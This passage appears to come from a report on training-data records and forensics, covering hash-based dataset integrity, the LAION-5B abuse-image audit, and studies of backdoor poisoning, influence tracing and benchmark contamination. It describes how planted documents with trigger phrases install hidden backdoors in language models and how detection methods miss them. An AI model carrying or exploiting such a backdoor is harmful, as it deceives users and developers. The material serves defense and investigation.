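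A perceptual hash is meant to tolerate such changes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the usual steps in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The software reduces the image to a standard size, often converting it to gray, then extracts features and turns them into a string of bits. Two images match if their strings are the same or differ by less than a set amount.

A crude perceptual hash might divide the picture into four squares and write 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. If the squares have brightness 200, 180, 40 and 60, the average is 120 and the hash is 1100. After re-encoding, the values might be 198, 183, 41 and 58, which still give 1100. But any picture with a bright top half and a dark bottom half also gives 1100, whether it shows a beach or a parked car. Real functions use many more features, but they also have to ignore some differences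 between images.

An attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues therefore reject perceptual hashes as a defense, including the kind that came with COYO-700M, and conclude that protecting a list without losing much of it will take new ideas. Mistakes also happen without an attacker. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA on unaltered photographs and found that different faces gave the same or nearly the same hash far more often than the hash length would suggest. NeuralHash also often failed to match images that looked alike.

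Someone who wants to keep planted images out needs exact hashes and has to accept the losses. Perceptual hashes are better for finding altered copies of a known image, if someone can review the matches.

### Public versions of a dataset

Hashes protect users only if they all get the same, unaltered list. Someone who breaks into the maintainer's server can change an image's address and its hash together, and perhaps send the altered list only to selected users. Carlini and colleagues propose publishing every version of a list, with its addresses, captions and hashes, in a public log like the one Laurie and colleagues define for website certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same version, and anyone could look for wrong captions or expired addresses. The proposal also covers download tools, since a tampered tool could skip the hash check or insert other images.

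A public log wouldn't help with data that was already bad when the maintainer first hashed it. Wikipedia, for instance, publishes snapshots of all its articles on a known schedule and saves the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is saved. Volunteers may undo the edit within the hour, but the snapshot will still contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have planted edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring defenses such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They suggest saving the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for five minutes.

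### Searching LAION-5B for known illegal images

In 2023 researchers also used hashes to look for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Developers had trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, so researchers can search for these images without viewing them. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined PhotoDNA and exact hashes with image classifiers and a search for images similar to those already found. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the researchers did not view abuse content and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible.

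The researchers searched more than 32 million entries and confirmed 1,008 illegal images, some of which were in the dataset more than once, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The study also found thousands of other suspected items, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

The study calls the result a "significant undercount", and IT World Canada lists the reasons. The hash lists are incomplete, so an illegal image that nobody has reported produces no match. The researchers also had no access to the original images, so they could hash only what was still online. Some of the content had already disappeared, so a model trained a year earlier may have used images that nobody could examine anymore.

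LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) gives the results of matching the dataset against three sets of hashes:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

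The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION counts 2,236 links in all, presumably because the lists overlap. It removed all of them.

LAION could do this because it already had a manifest of image hashes, which it had computed in early 2023, after hearing of the poisoning study, to stop anyone from swapping images. It could compare those hashes with the lists without visiting any URLs, so it could also identify images that had since gone offline. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were dead, and an audit that depended on live websites would have missed those images. The manifest still can't identify an image that disappeared before anyone made the copy that LAION hashed.

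LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. Some of the links are dead, so the number is an upper bound for links to images on the lists, but not for illegal images in general. The matching was exact, so it would have missed resized copies of listed images and any image not yet on a list. LAION seems to have allowed for this, because it also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had rated very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords.

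### Copies already downloaded

Withdrawing the list had no effect on images that people had already saved. LAION said in December 2023 that its datasets contain only links, so there was no central store of images to clean. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images too, unless they had taken extraordinary measures. The Stanford report could only urge people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or "work with intermediaries to clean the material" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). LAION made a similar appeal, but neither Stanford nor LAION could see who had copies or check whether those people complied.

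Re-LAION-5B makes it easier for people who hold copies of the images to clean them. They can compare the old list with the new one and delete every image that is missing from the new one. They can't tell from the comparison which links were illegal, because only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries was. The comparison requires them to have kept the address of each image, which img2dataset saves by default. Deleting the files doesn't change a model already trained on them.

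### Official advice on hashing training data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. For lists like LAION's, the guidance largely adopts the proposals of Carlini and colleagues. It recommends that maintainers attach a hash to all the raw data they list, and that users check the hash during the download and discard any data that fails. Following this for Conceptual Captions in 2023 would have left users with a third of the original images.

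The guidance also asks maintainers to download the data again from time to time, and to remove any changed image from the list or flag it for review. Maintainers could recover much of the data lost to strict checking by reviewing the changed images and publishing new hashes for the harmless ones, but this would be a lot of work for 1.8 million images.

Once a developer has the data, NSA recommends a signed, append-only database. Whoever revises an item signs the change, and a permanently resized or cropped image gets its own entry. The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data. NSA also accepts that developers may have to delete old material, which conflicts with keeping an append-only database. A hashed manifest eases this conflict because the developer can delete an image and keep its hash.

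The advice is much weaker for text and images that a developer collects directly from the web. Nobody has reviewed an original version, so there is no trusted hash to compare with. The developer can still hash each page on arrival, but that only detects later changes. NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. It advises organizations that lack the resources to check such data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist.

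## The 250-document experiments: tracing planted text through a run

An attacker can poison a language model by publishing text online and waiting for developers to collect it, without taking over old web addresses. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents this takes. The study, by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest of its kind at the time.

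Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of planted documents fixed and increased the size of the model and its dataset.

The researchers planted a harmless backdoor, a hidden behavior meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To make each planted document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of a document in the Pile, added the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and followed it with 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose gibberish partly because they could test for it during training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests only shows up after the developers have trained the model to refuse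 them.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

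Each test compared the perplexity of a model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the larger models trained on more clean data, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

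The timing also depended on how many planted documents the model had already trained on. In Anthropic's published charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total. The charts use the expected number of documents at each point in training, while an ordering log would give the exact number.

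The study does not establish whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful backdoors. Later training may remove a backdoor. In a simplified version of safety training, 2,000 examples of the desired behavior nearly eliminated a backdoor from a Pythia model. However, Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived in larger models.

### How the planted text falls into batches

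Random scattering rarely puts two planted documents in the same batch. With Pythia's batch size, the 13-billion-parameter run would have taken about 124,000 steps, with a planted document appearing about every 500 steps. To test whether bunching the planted documents together matters, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from about the halfway point, using its published code, checkpoints and optimizer states.

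This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. In each planted window, the researchers inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They varied the share of planted windows in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Each batch had 1,024 windows, so a poisoned batch contained about 102, 256 or 512 planted windows.

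When the share of planted windows in each poisoned batch was the same, the attack needed about the same number of planted windows whether poisoned batches came one after another or with four clean batches in between. With a larger share, the attack needed more planted windows in total, though slightly fewer steps.

The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates on planted text. If 512 planted windows fill half of a single batch, they produce only one update, while the same windows spread at 10% per batch produce five. A manifest would list the same windows in both cases, and only an ordering log would show the difference. This probably matters little for realistic attacks, because the effect appeared only when each poisoned batch contained many planted windows.

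The arrangement also affected how quickly the backdoor faded. The researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after three arrangements, and the rate differed in each. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers didn't propose one.

They also poisoned the model at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 with the same learning rate. Each time, four batches made up entirely of planted windows were enough to install the backdoor. Early poisoning may still be harder to notice. Just after the attack, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too. Clean training soon stopped the model from responding to these phrases, but the backdoor itself faded slowly.

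In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the learning rate strongly affected how well the planted examples worked. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of planted examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. With the open model Llama 3.1 8B, 100 planted examples at the end of fine-tuning worked well when the learning rate was constant but not when it fell toward zero. A log for investigating poisoning should therefore include the learning rate at each step.

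### An investigation with a full log

Suppose a developer has trained a model on Pythia's schedule, with 143,000 steps and windows of 2,048 tokens. The developer has kept the text, a manifest listing each document's source, and a log of the windows used at each step. Someone has scattered 250 documents like those in the study through the data. A user then reports that a certain phrase makes the model write nonsense.

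1. Find the documents. The investigator searches the text for the phrase and finds it in, say, 262 documents. Twelve are ordinary computer-help pages, and the other 250 turn into gibberish right after the phrase.
2. Find the sources. The manifest shows that 170 of the 250 came from one account on a code-sharing site and 80 from an abandoned blog. The investigator then reads everything else from those two sources, because the same attacker may have planted documents with a different phrase.
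3. Find the steps. The planted documents average 1,680 tokens, so each has about an 82% chance of being cut in two at the edge of a window. The 250 documents therefore occupy about 455 windows, and because the software shuffles windows after cutting them, the two parts of a document usually turn up at unrelated steps. About 200 of those windows don't contain the phrase, so a search of the windows alone would miss them.
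4. Find the last clean checkpoint. If the windows are evenly scattered, the first will probably come at around step 310. The last checkpoint before that is from step 256.
5. Test the checkpoints. The investigator tries the phrase on a series of checkpoints and compares the results with the number of planted documents used by then. If the model already wrote gibberish at step 256, these documents can't be the cause.

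The clean checkpoint is of little use, because restarting from it means repeating 99.8% of the run. The developer might consider the checkpoint at step 56,000, when the model had used fewer than 100 of the planted documents. So few documents weren't enough to create the backdoor in the study, but the checkpoint is not clean, and a different backdoor might need fewer. If all the planted text had come from a source used only in the final stage of training, the developer could repeat only that stage, which is about 1% of the run for a model like OLMo 2 1B.

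### The same investigation with hashes only

If the developer had deleted the text and kept only a SHA-256 hash of each document and the steps that used it, the investigation would fail at the first search, because a hash of a whole document can't be searched for a phrase. Investigators also couldn't feasibly guess the text and check it against the hashes, because each document contains at least 400 random tokens.

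| Question | With hashes and steps only | What the developer would have needed to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which documents contain the phrase? | No answer | Sealed copies of the text |
| Where did they come from? | No answer | The source of each document |
| What else came from there? | No answer | The source of each document |
| Did the model train on a page that someone has found? | Yes or no, if the copy is exact | – |
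| When did the model first train on planted text? | Only the earliest step for pages already found | Sealed copies of the text |

The hashes become useful when someone finds a planted page, perhaps in a web archive or another developer's dataset. The investigator runs the page through the original cleaning code, computes its hash and looks up the training steps that used it. But all 250 documents are different, so the hash of one can't be used to find the other 249. The investigator can't declare a checkpoint unaffected by the planted text if the model may have trained on an undiscovered document before that checkpoint.

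If each hash is recorded with its source, an investigator who matches one document can find the website or account it came from, then every other document from that source and the training steps that used them. The investigator still can't tell which of those documents contained the phrase unless the pages are online and unchanged, which is no safer to assume for text than for images.

Investigators could answer all the questions in the table if they had sealed copies of the text and the manifest also listed sources. The developer would encrypt the text, possibly leave the key with a third party, and open the copy only for an investigation. Investigators could then use the hashes to check that nobody had altered the copy since the developer made the manifest.

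### When nobody knows the phrase

Even the full text may not help an investigator who has seen a bad answer but doesn't know what triggered it. The trigger also might not appear in the data at all. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) constructed training text that taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the text. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They proposed the method to help dataset owners detect use of their data, but searching the text wouldn't reveal an attacker's secret phrase either.

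Investigators can look for the trigger phrase by letting the model generate text freely, in case it has memorized some of the planted data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

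*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces a model's misbehavior back to the poisoned training data. The method is for image and malware classifiers. It requires the model, all its training data and one input that the attack caused the model to misclassify.

1. For each training example, estimate how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model forgot it.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters, putting those with similar effects together.
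3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster, then try the bad input again. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer, that cluster is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
4. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until no more innocent clusters turn up.

In one test, the model's loss for the wrong answer was 0.09, and a lower loss means more confidence in that answer. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while forgetting the planted images raised it to 6.91. Shan and colleagues tested whole clusters because a single planted example usually has little effect. When they estimated the influence of examples one at a time, precision and recall stayed below 69% on a small image dataset. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days.

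Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged had been planted (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of all planted examples (recall). A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Attackers who knew the method could do little to evade it. In one test, adding decoy data lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1% but also lowered the attack's success rate to 21%.

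Those figures might not hold for 250 documents in a web-sized dataset. In the main ImageNet test, 10% of the 1.28 million images were planted, so a precision of 99.1% means that the method wrongly flagged about 1,150 images, or one in 1,000 of those that weren't planted. At the same rate, a search of the Pile's 210 million documents would wrongly flag about 210,000, along with the 250 planted ones. The investigator would need another clue, such as a shared source, to shorten the list.

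### Tracing the behavior of language models

Newer methods work on language models, but most of the good results come from fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger produced a wrong answer only in some contexts. Other examples paired the same trigger with the correct answer, so a search for the phrase would have returned both kinds of example.

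Their best results came from TracIn, a method that checks whether training on an example pushes the weights in the direction that strengthens a chosen behavior, and combines the results from several checkpoints. When they defined the behavior as the score the model gave to the wrong answer, 95% of the examples in the top 5% of the ranking were planted. That share fell to 57% when they used the average error over the whole response, and to 12%, about the same as random selection, when they used the error on the explanation alone. An investigator therefore needs both the training data and a precise description of the misbehavior. Removing the top-ranked 10% of the data cut the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

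*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect results in a simpler case, with 250 planted examples in a set of 5,000. The successful method traced the model's internal representations, while methods based on the gradient, the change an example would make to the weights, did poorly.

The cause can also look unrelated to the behavior. Fine-tuning a model on insecure program code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples against such answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 87% of the time for one model and 60% for another (chance would give 50%). Both results are much too weak to identify a particular document as the cause. The method is fast, though. It processed 939,343 examples in about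 an hour on eight processors, and at that rate would take about nine days to process the Pile.

The evidence is less encouraging for pretraining, the long first stage in which Souly and colleagues planted their documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the text that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and checked whether influence estimates pointed to that text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites a study in which keyword search was better than an influence method at finding the documents that stated a fact, so it makes sense to search for the phrase first if it is known.

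Different methods can also disagree about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. An investigator accusing a supplier should therefore report the results of several methods, including any that found nothing.

A developer can also prepare for such questions during training. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tag its responses with the dataset responsible for them. This could shorten a search considerably, but the investigator would still need the manifest and log to find the document and the step at which the model trained on it.

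### Do logs deter or detect poisoning?

Shan and colleagues argue that traceback deters attackers because investigators need to catch an attacker only once. They offer no evidence of how attackers behave, and the argument is weak for text from the public web, where a log can lead to a web address or an account but the person behind it may be anonymous. They also say that naming a culprit requires reliable records of where the data came from and a human check, since an attacker might try to frame an innocent supplier.

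Deterrence is more plausible when the developer knows who supplied the data, as with a paid vendor. It could also work in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without sharing their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for identifying the participants responsible for an attack.

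The case that logs detect poisoning is even weaker, because a planted document's entry looks like any other. Someone has to inspect the text to find the problem, and a developer can do that without an ordering log. Automatic filters can also miss small attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image and text data. In one type of attack, it found none of the planted examples at any of the four poisoning rates tested below 5%, even though it discarded 10% of the data each time. And if the developer planted the text, they may leave it out of the log.

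Usually, only a model's behavior can give investigators a reason to suspect poisoning. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers cases where the training data is missing or the attacker has deleted it. It found that some poisoned models got unusual scores on truthfulness tests, and that poisoned models were easier to persuade to break their safety rules.

Good records make a large difference once a developer suspects poisoning. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Developers who have kept the training text can even search it with methods that didn't exist when the model was trained, but they lose most of that advantage if they have kept only hashes.

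## Ten experiments in one training run: contamination and the influence of single examples

An ordering log records when a model trained on a document, but not how the document affected the model. Researchers can measure that effect by planting text at known steps and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run. Training a new model for every question is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one run in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025).

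The researchers retrained OLMo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the first 210 billion tokens of its shuffled data. The new model had the same initial weights and the same batches as AI2's original, except where an experiment changed the text. The run took 100,000 steps, or 15 days on eight processors. Because AI2 had published the data order and the checkpoints, the researchers could use the original for comparison instead of doing a second full run. They only trained its checkpoint from step 90,000 for another 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate to zero as they did for their own model. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the altered data.

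The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. Most of the inserted text was scattered evenly over the run, but some experiments needed a schedule:

| Experiment | Change to the data | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | Test questions and answers, 4 to 144 times each | Whole run, plus a separate group between 30 and 60 billion tokens |
| Forgetting | Entire batches replaced with similar text | Steps 10,001, 20,001 and so on to 90,001 |
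| Watermarks | Random noise added to the numbers that represent some of the text | At regular intervals |
| Verbatim completion | Every exact copy of 1,000 passages removed | Whole run |
| Knowledge | Paraphrased texts about invented subjects | Whole run, in amounts revised every 1,000 steps |

The other five experiments added mathematics problems, conversations that ended in secret tokens, two backdoors, news articles, and ordinary text from the unused part of the dataset. Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for the news articles or the ordinary text.

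In the knowledge experiment, the data depended on the model's test results. Every 1,000 steps, the software measured how likely the model was to give the right answers about the invented subjects. If the result was more than 5% below a steadily rising target, the software doubled the number of texts for the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, it halved the number. The researchers later limited these changes because they caused sudden jumps. A seed and the original files wouldn't be enough to reconstruct the data, because a rerun with slightly different rounding could insert a different number of texts.

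### Checking for interference

Experiments that share a run can affect one another. For example, if the mathematics problems also made the model better at the leaked test questions, the contamination results would be wrong. To look for such effects, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint for 100 steps with one experiment's text making up about 1% of the data, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments they could test this way. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with all of them together. To measure how much the scores varied by chance, they trained for 2,000 steps with nothing inserted.

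The method can detect interference between benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. The researchers found that the experiments themselves had no significant effects on one another. The results were similar with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

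A 100-step trial can't rule out interference that builds up over 100,000 steps. It also can't test an experiment that removes text, because the checkpoint has already trained on that text. The results of the full run are more reassuring. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five reached the same broad conclusions. The experiments also had little effect on the model's overall performance. It answered 55.15% of 10,000 unleaked benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

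### How much a leaked test raises the score

A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. To find out how much the score rises, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted 8,000 questions into the training data four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and 2,000 more 144 times. Each question in the last group appeared about once every 700 steps. By the end of training, the model scored about 1 percentage point higher on questions repeated four times than on questions that were not inserted, and 19 points higher on those repeated 144 times.

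*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that used the same questions, found a much larger effect. Its 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on unleaked questions, 68% on questions repeated four times and 95% on those repeated 144 times. The two studies' models were almost the same size, but the earlier one had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and the later one on about 140. This difference in the amount of other text probably explains much of the gap, although the studies also differed in other ways, such as how they formatted the questions. In the earlier study, repeating questions 12 times raised a 124-million-parameter model's score by 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter, but had no detectable effect at 300.

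The effect fades because the model keeps training. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into the data of a 124-million-parameter model only between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on every group of leaked questions. After 12.5 billion, it had no advantage, even on questions repeated 144 times.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this test on their larger model and got a less clear result. After 150 billion tokens of further training, the advantage from 144 repeats was smaller but still statistically significant, so heavy contamination may never wear off completely. The advantage from four repeats was also significant, but those from 12 and 36 were not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly to begin with.

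The data the model trains on afterwards also matters. When Bordt and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the effect stopped fading before it reached zero. Judging how much the effect has faded therefore requires a log of both the contaminated steps and how much new text came later.

The spacing of the repeats also mattered. Questions that appeared mostly early in training had the smallest effect. Questions spread evenly over the run had the largest effect, larger than that of questions concentrated near the end.

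Bordt and colleagues also tested a larger model by inserting four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of an OLMo 7B checkpoint. Accuracy on these benchmarks rose by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and the other two were still about 2 points too high.

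So a test that leaked early in a long run may have little effect on the final score. The file of test questions that Marin's developers found was more worrying because it was in the final phase of training, which left little time for its effect to fade.

### Finding a question inside a longer page

Finding out when a question leaked requires first finding it in the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions such as "Bones support the body. What pulls and pushes on bones to move them?" If a teacher's web page contains this question among forty others, a hash of the whole page doesn't help find it, just as it doesn't help find a trigger phrase.

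Developers usually search for shared word sequences, or n-grams. The bones question has 13 words, so it contains six overlapping sequences of eight words. The software indexes the eight-word sequences from all the test questions, then flags any page of training text that contains one of them.

Choosing the sequence length involves a compromise between missing reworded copies and matching unrelated text. If the teacher had written "pulls and tugs" instead of "pulls and pushes", all six sequences would fail to match, because each contains the eighth word. With five-word sequences, four of the nine would still match, but one of those is "on bones to move them", which could appear in any anatomy text.

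This kind of search requires the training text, or at least hashes of short overlapping fragments (rolling hashes). It's best to search the windows as well as the documents, because a match in a window directly identifies the training step.

Finding a match doesn't show that the match affected the score. According to Bordt and colleagues, OpenAI used shared sequences to divide benchmark questions into "clean" and "dirty" ones for its GPT-3 report, and many developers have done the same since. In its Llama 3 report, Meta estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. But dirty questions may be easier anyway, for instance because they cover facts that many web pages mention. Bordt and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting questions chosen at random.

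Removing exact copies of a test may also leave related text behind. All the common benchmarks that Bordt and colleagues examined contained questions nearly identical to others, or passages that revealed the answer to another question. They had to filter these out to compare leaked and unleaked questions fairly.

In their verbatim-completion experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 passages that the original model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, and removed every exact copy from the new model's training data. The new model could still complete 74% of them. Many of these were software licenses and other standard wording, so the model presumably learned them from slightly different versions that remained in the data. A search of the training data for an exact passage can therefore find nothing even though the model can reproduce it word for word.

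### TracIn: adding up the steps that used an example

Planting text works for questions that researchers think of before training. Once a model is trained, they have to estimate the influence of each example it was trained on. The previous section described TracIn as a way to find planted examples in fine-tuning data. Its formula, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), also shows why the order of training matters.

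The method starts from the loss on a test example, meaning whatever output the investigator wants to explain. Each training step raises or lowers that loss a little. TracIn credits a training example with the changes at the steps that used it. For training example *z* and test example *z′*, the formula is:

TracIn(*z*, *z′*) = sum, over every step *t* that used *z*, of *η*ₜ × ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z′*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ₜ, *z*)

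Here *η*ₜ is the learning rate at step *t* and *w*ₜ is the weights just before it. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the rate at which the loss on an example changes with each weight. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products. A positive result means training on *z* also reduced the loss on *z′*. With several examples in a batch, the result is divided by the batch size.

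A toy model has a single weight, which starts at 0. The loss on an example is half the squared distance between the weight and the example's target, so the gradient is the weight minus the target. Example A has target 4, example B has target 2, and the test example has target 3. The learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves the weight halfway to the target of the example used.

If A comes first, the test gradient is −3 and A's gradient is −4, so A's influence is 0.5 × (−3) × (−4) = 6. The weight moves to 2, which is B's target, so B's gradient and influence are both 0.

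If B comes first, its influence is 0.5 × (−3) × (−2) = 3, and the weight moves to 1. The test gradient is now −2 and A's gradient is −3, so A's influence is also 3.

| Order | A's influence | B's influence | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, then A | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

The data is the same in both cases, but B gets either half the credit or none. (The estimates are too high because the formula assumes small steps. They add up to 6 in both orders, while the test loss actually fell by 4 in one and by about 4.4 in the other.)

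The full formula needs the weights at every step that used the example, and no developer saves them all. Garima and colleagues therefore proposed a version that calculates the gradients only at saved checkpoints and ignores when the example was used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. In the toy run with B first, B's step reduced the test loss from 4.5 to 2. But if the only checkpoint is the final one, at weight 2.5, B's score is 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.125, which wrongly suggests that B did slight harm.

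Garima and colleagues regard ignoring the order as an improvement in one sense, because another run would use a different order. That makes sense for measuring how useful an example is in general, but someone who wants to know why a particular model behaves as it does needs the order that model used. With a log, they can at least calculate the gradients at the checkpoint closest to each time the example was used. They would also have to adapt the formula, since it assumes a simpler optimizer than the ones developers use for language models.

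### Which batches the final model retains

Pythia's published data order and checkpoints made it possible to measure memorization at different points in training without inserting test examples into the training data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* did this in 2024 by comparing text the models had trained on with text they hadn't. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, a model's score for predicting a batch rises by 30, while its score for unseen text rises by 20. General improvement at predicting text accounts for 20 of the 30, and the remaining 10 is the effect of training on that batch.

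The study sampled ten windows from each of ten batches in every 1,000-step interval. In the earlier part of the run, when the learning rate was higher, the models memorized batches more strongly right after training on them. But much of that effect later disappeared, and by the end of the first pass through the data, the models had retained the most recent batches best. The patterns were similar across model sizes, though larger models memorized more and for longer.

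Biderman and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about the same family of models. They gave the models the start of each window and checked whether the models reproduced the next tokens exactly. The number of memorized windows per batch varied about as much as chance would predict, with no clear trend over the run, so they concluded that training order had little effect. The later study suggests that different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement. This is plausible, because a text can become much easier for a model to predict even if the model can't reproduce it exactly.

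Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, used a simpler test. They measured the finished model's loss on every training batch and plotted the losses in training order, producing what they call a training re-evaluation curve. The curve dips where the model has retained more, and its lowest point often comes before the end of training. If the model had retained all batches equally well, the curve would be flat apart from random variation.

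Much of the shape comes from AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. At each step, before adding the new update, AdamW shrinks all the weights by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a setting called weight decay. Each update's direct contribution to the final weights is therefore its learning rate times the weight decay, reduced by all later shrinking.

Suppose that the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.1 for three steps, and that the learning rate then drops to a hundredth of its value for a fourth. The four updates have these shares in the final weights:

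| Step | Calculation | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.999 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.999 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last batch counts for almost nothing because the learning rate was so low when the model trained on it. (These numbers exaggerate. Real values are far smaller, and the shrinking takes place over thousands of steps.)

These shares alone don't predict the curve, because early updates also lose their effect as the other weights change around them. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a correction for how far training had progressed. They fitted it on models with 111 million parameters, and it predicted the shape of the curves for models up to 3.3 billion parameters with a correlation of about 98%. The calculation requires the learning rate at each step, the weight decay, the batch size, the amount of data and the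 number of parameters, but not the text.

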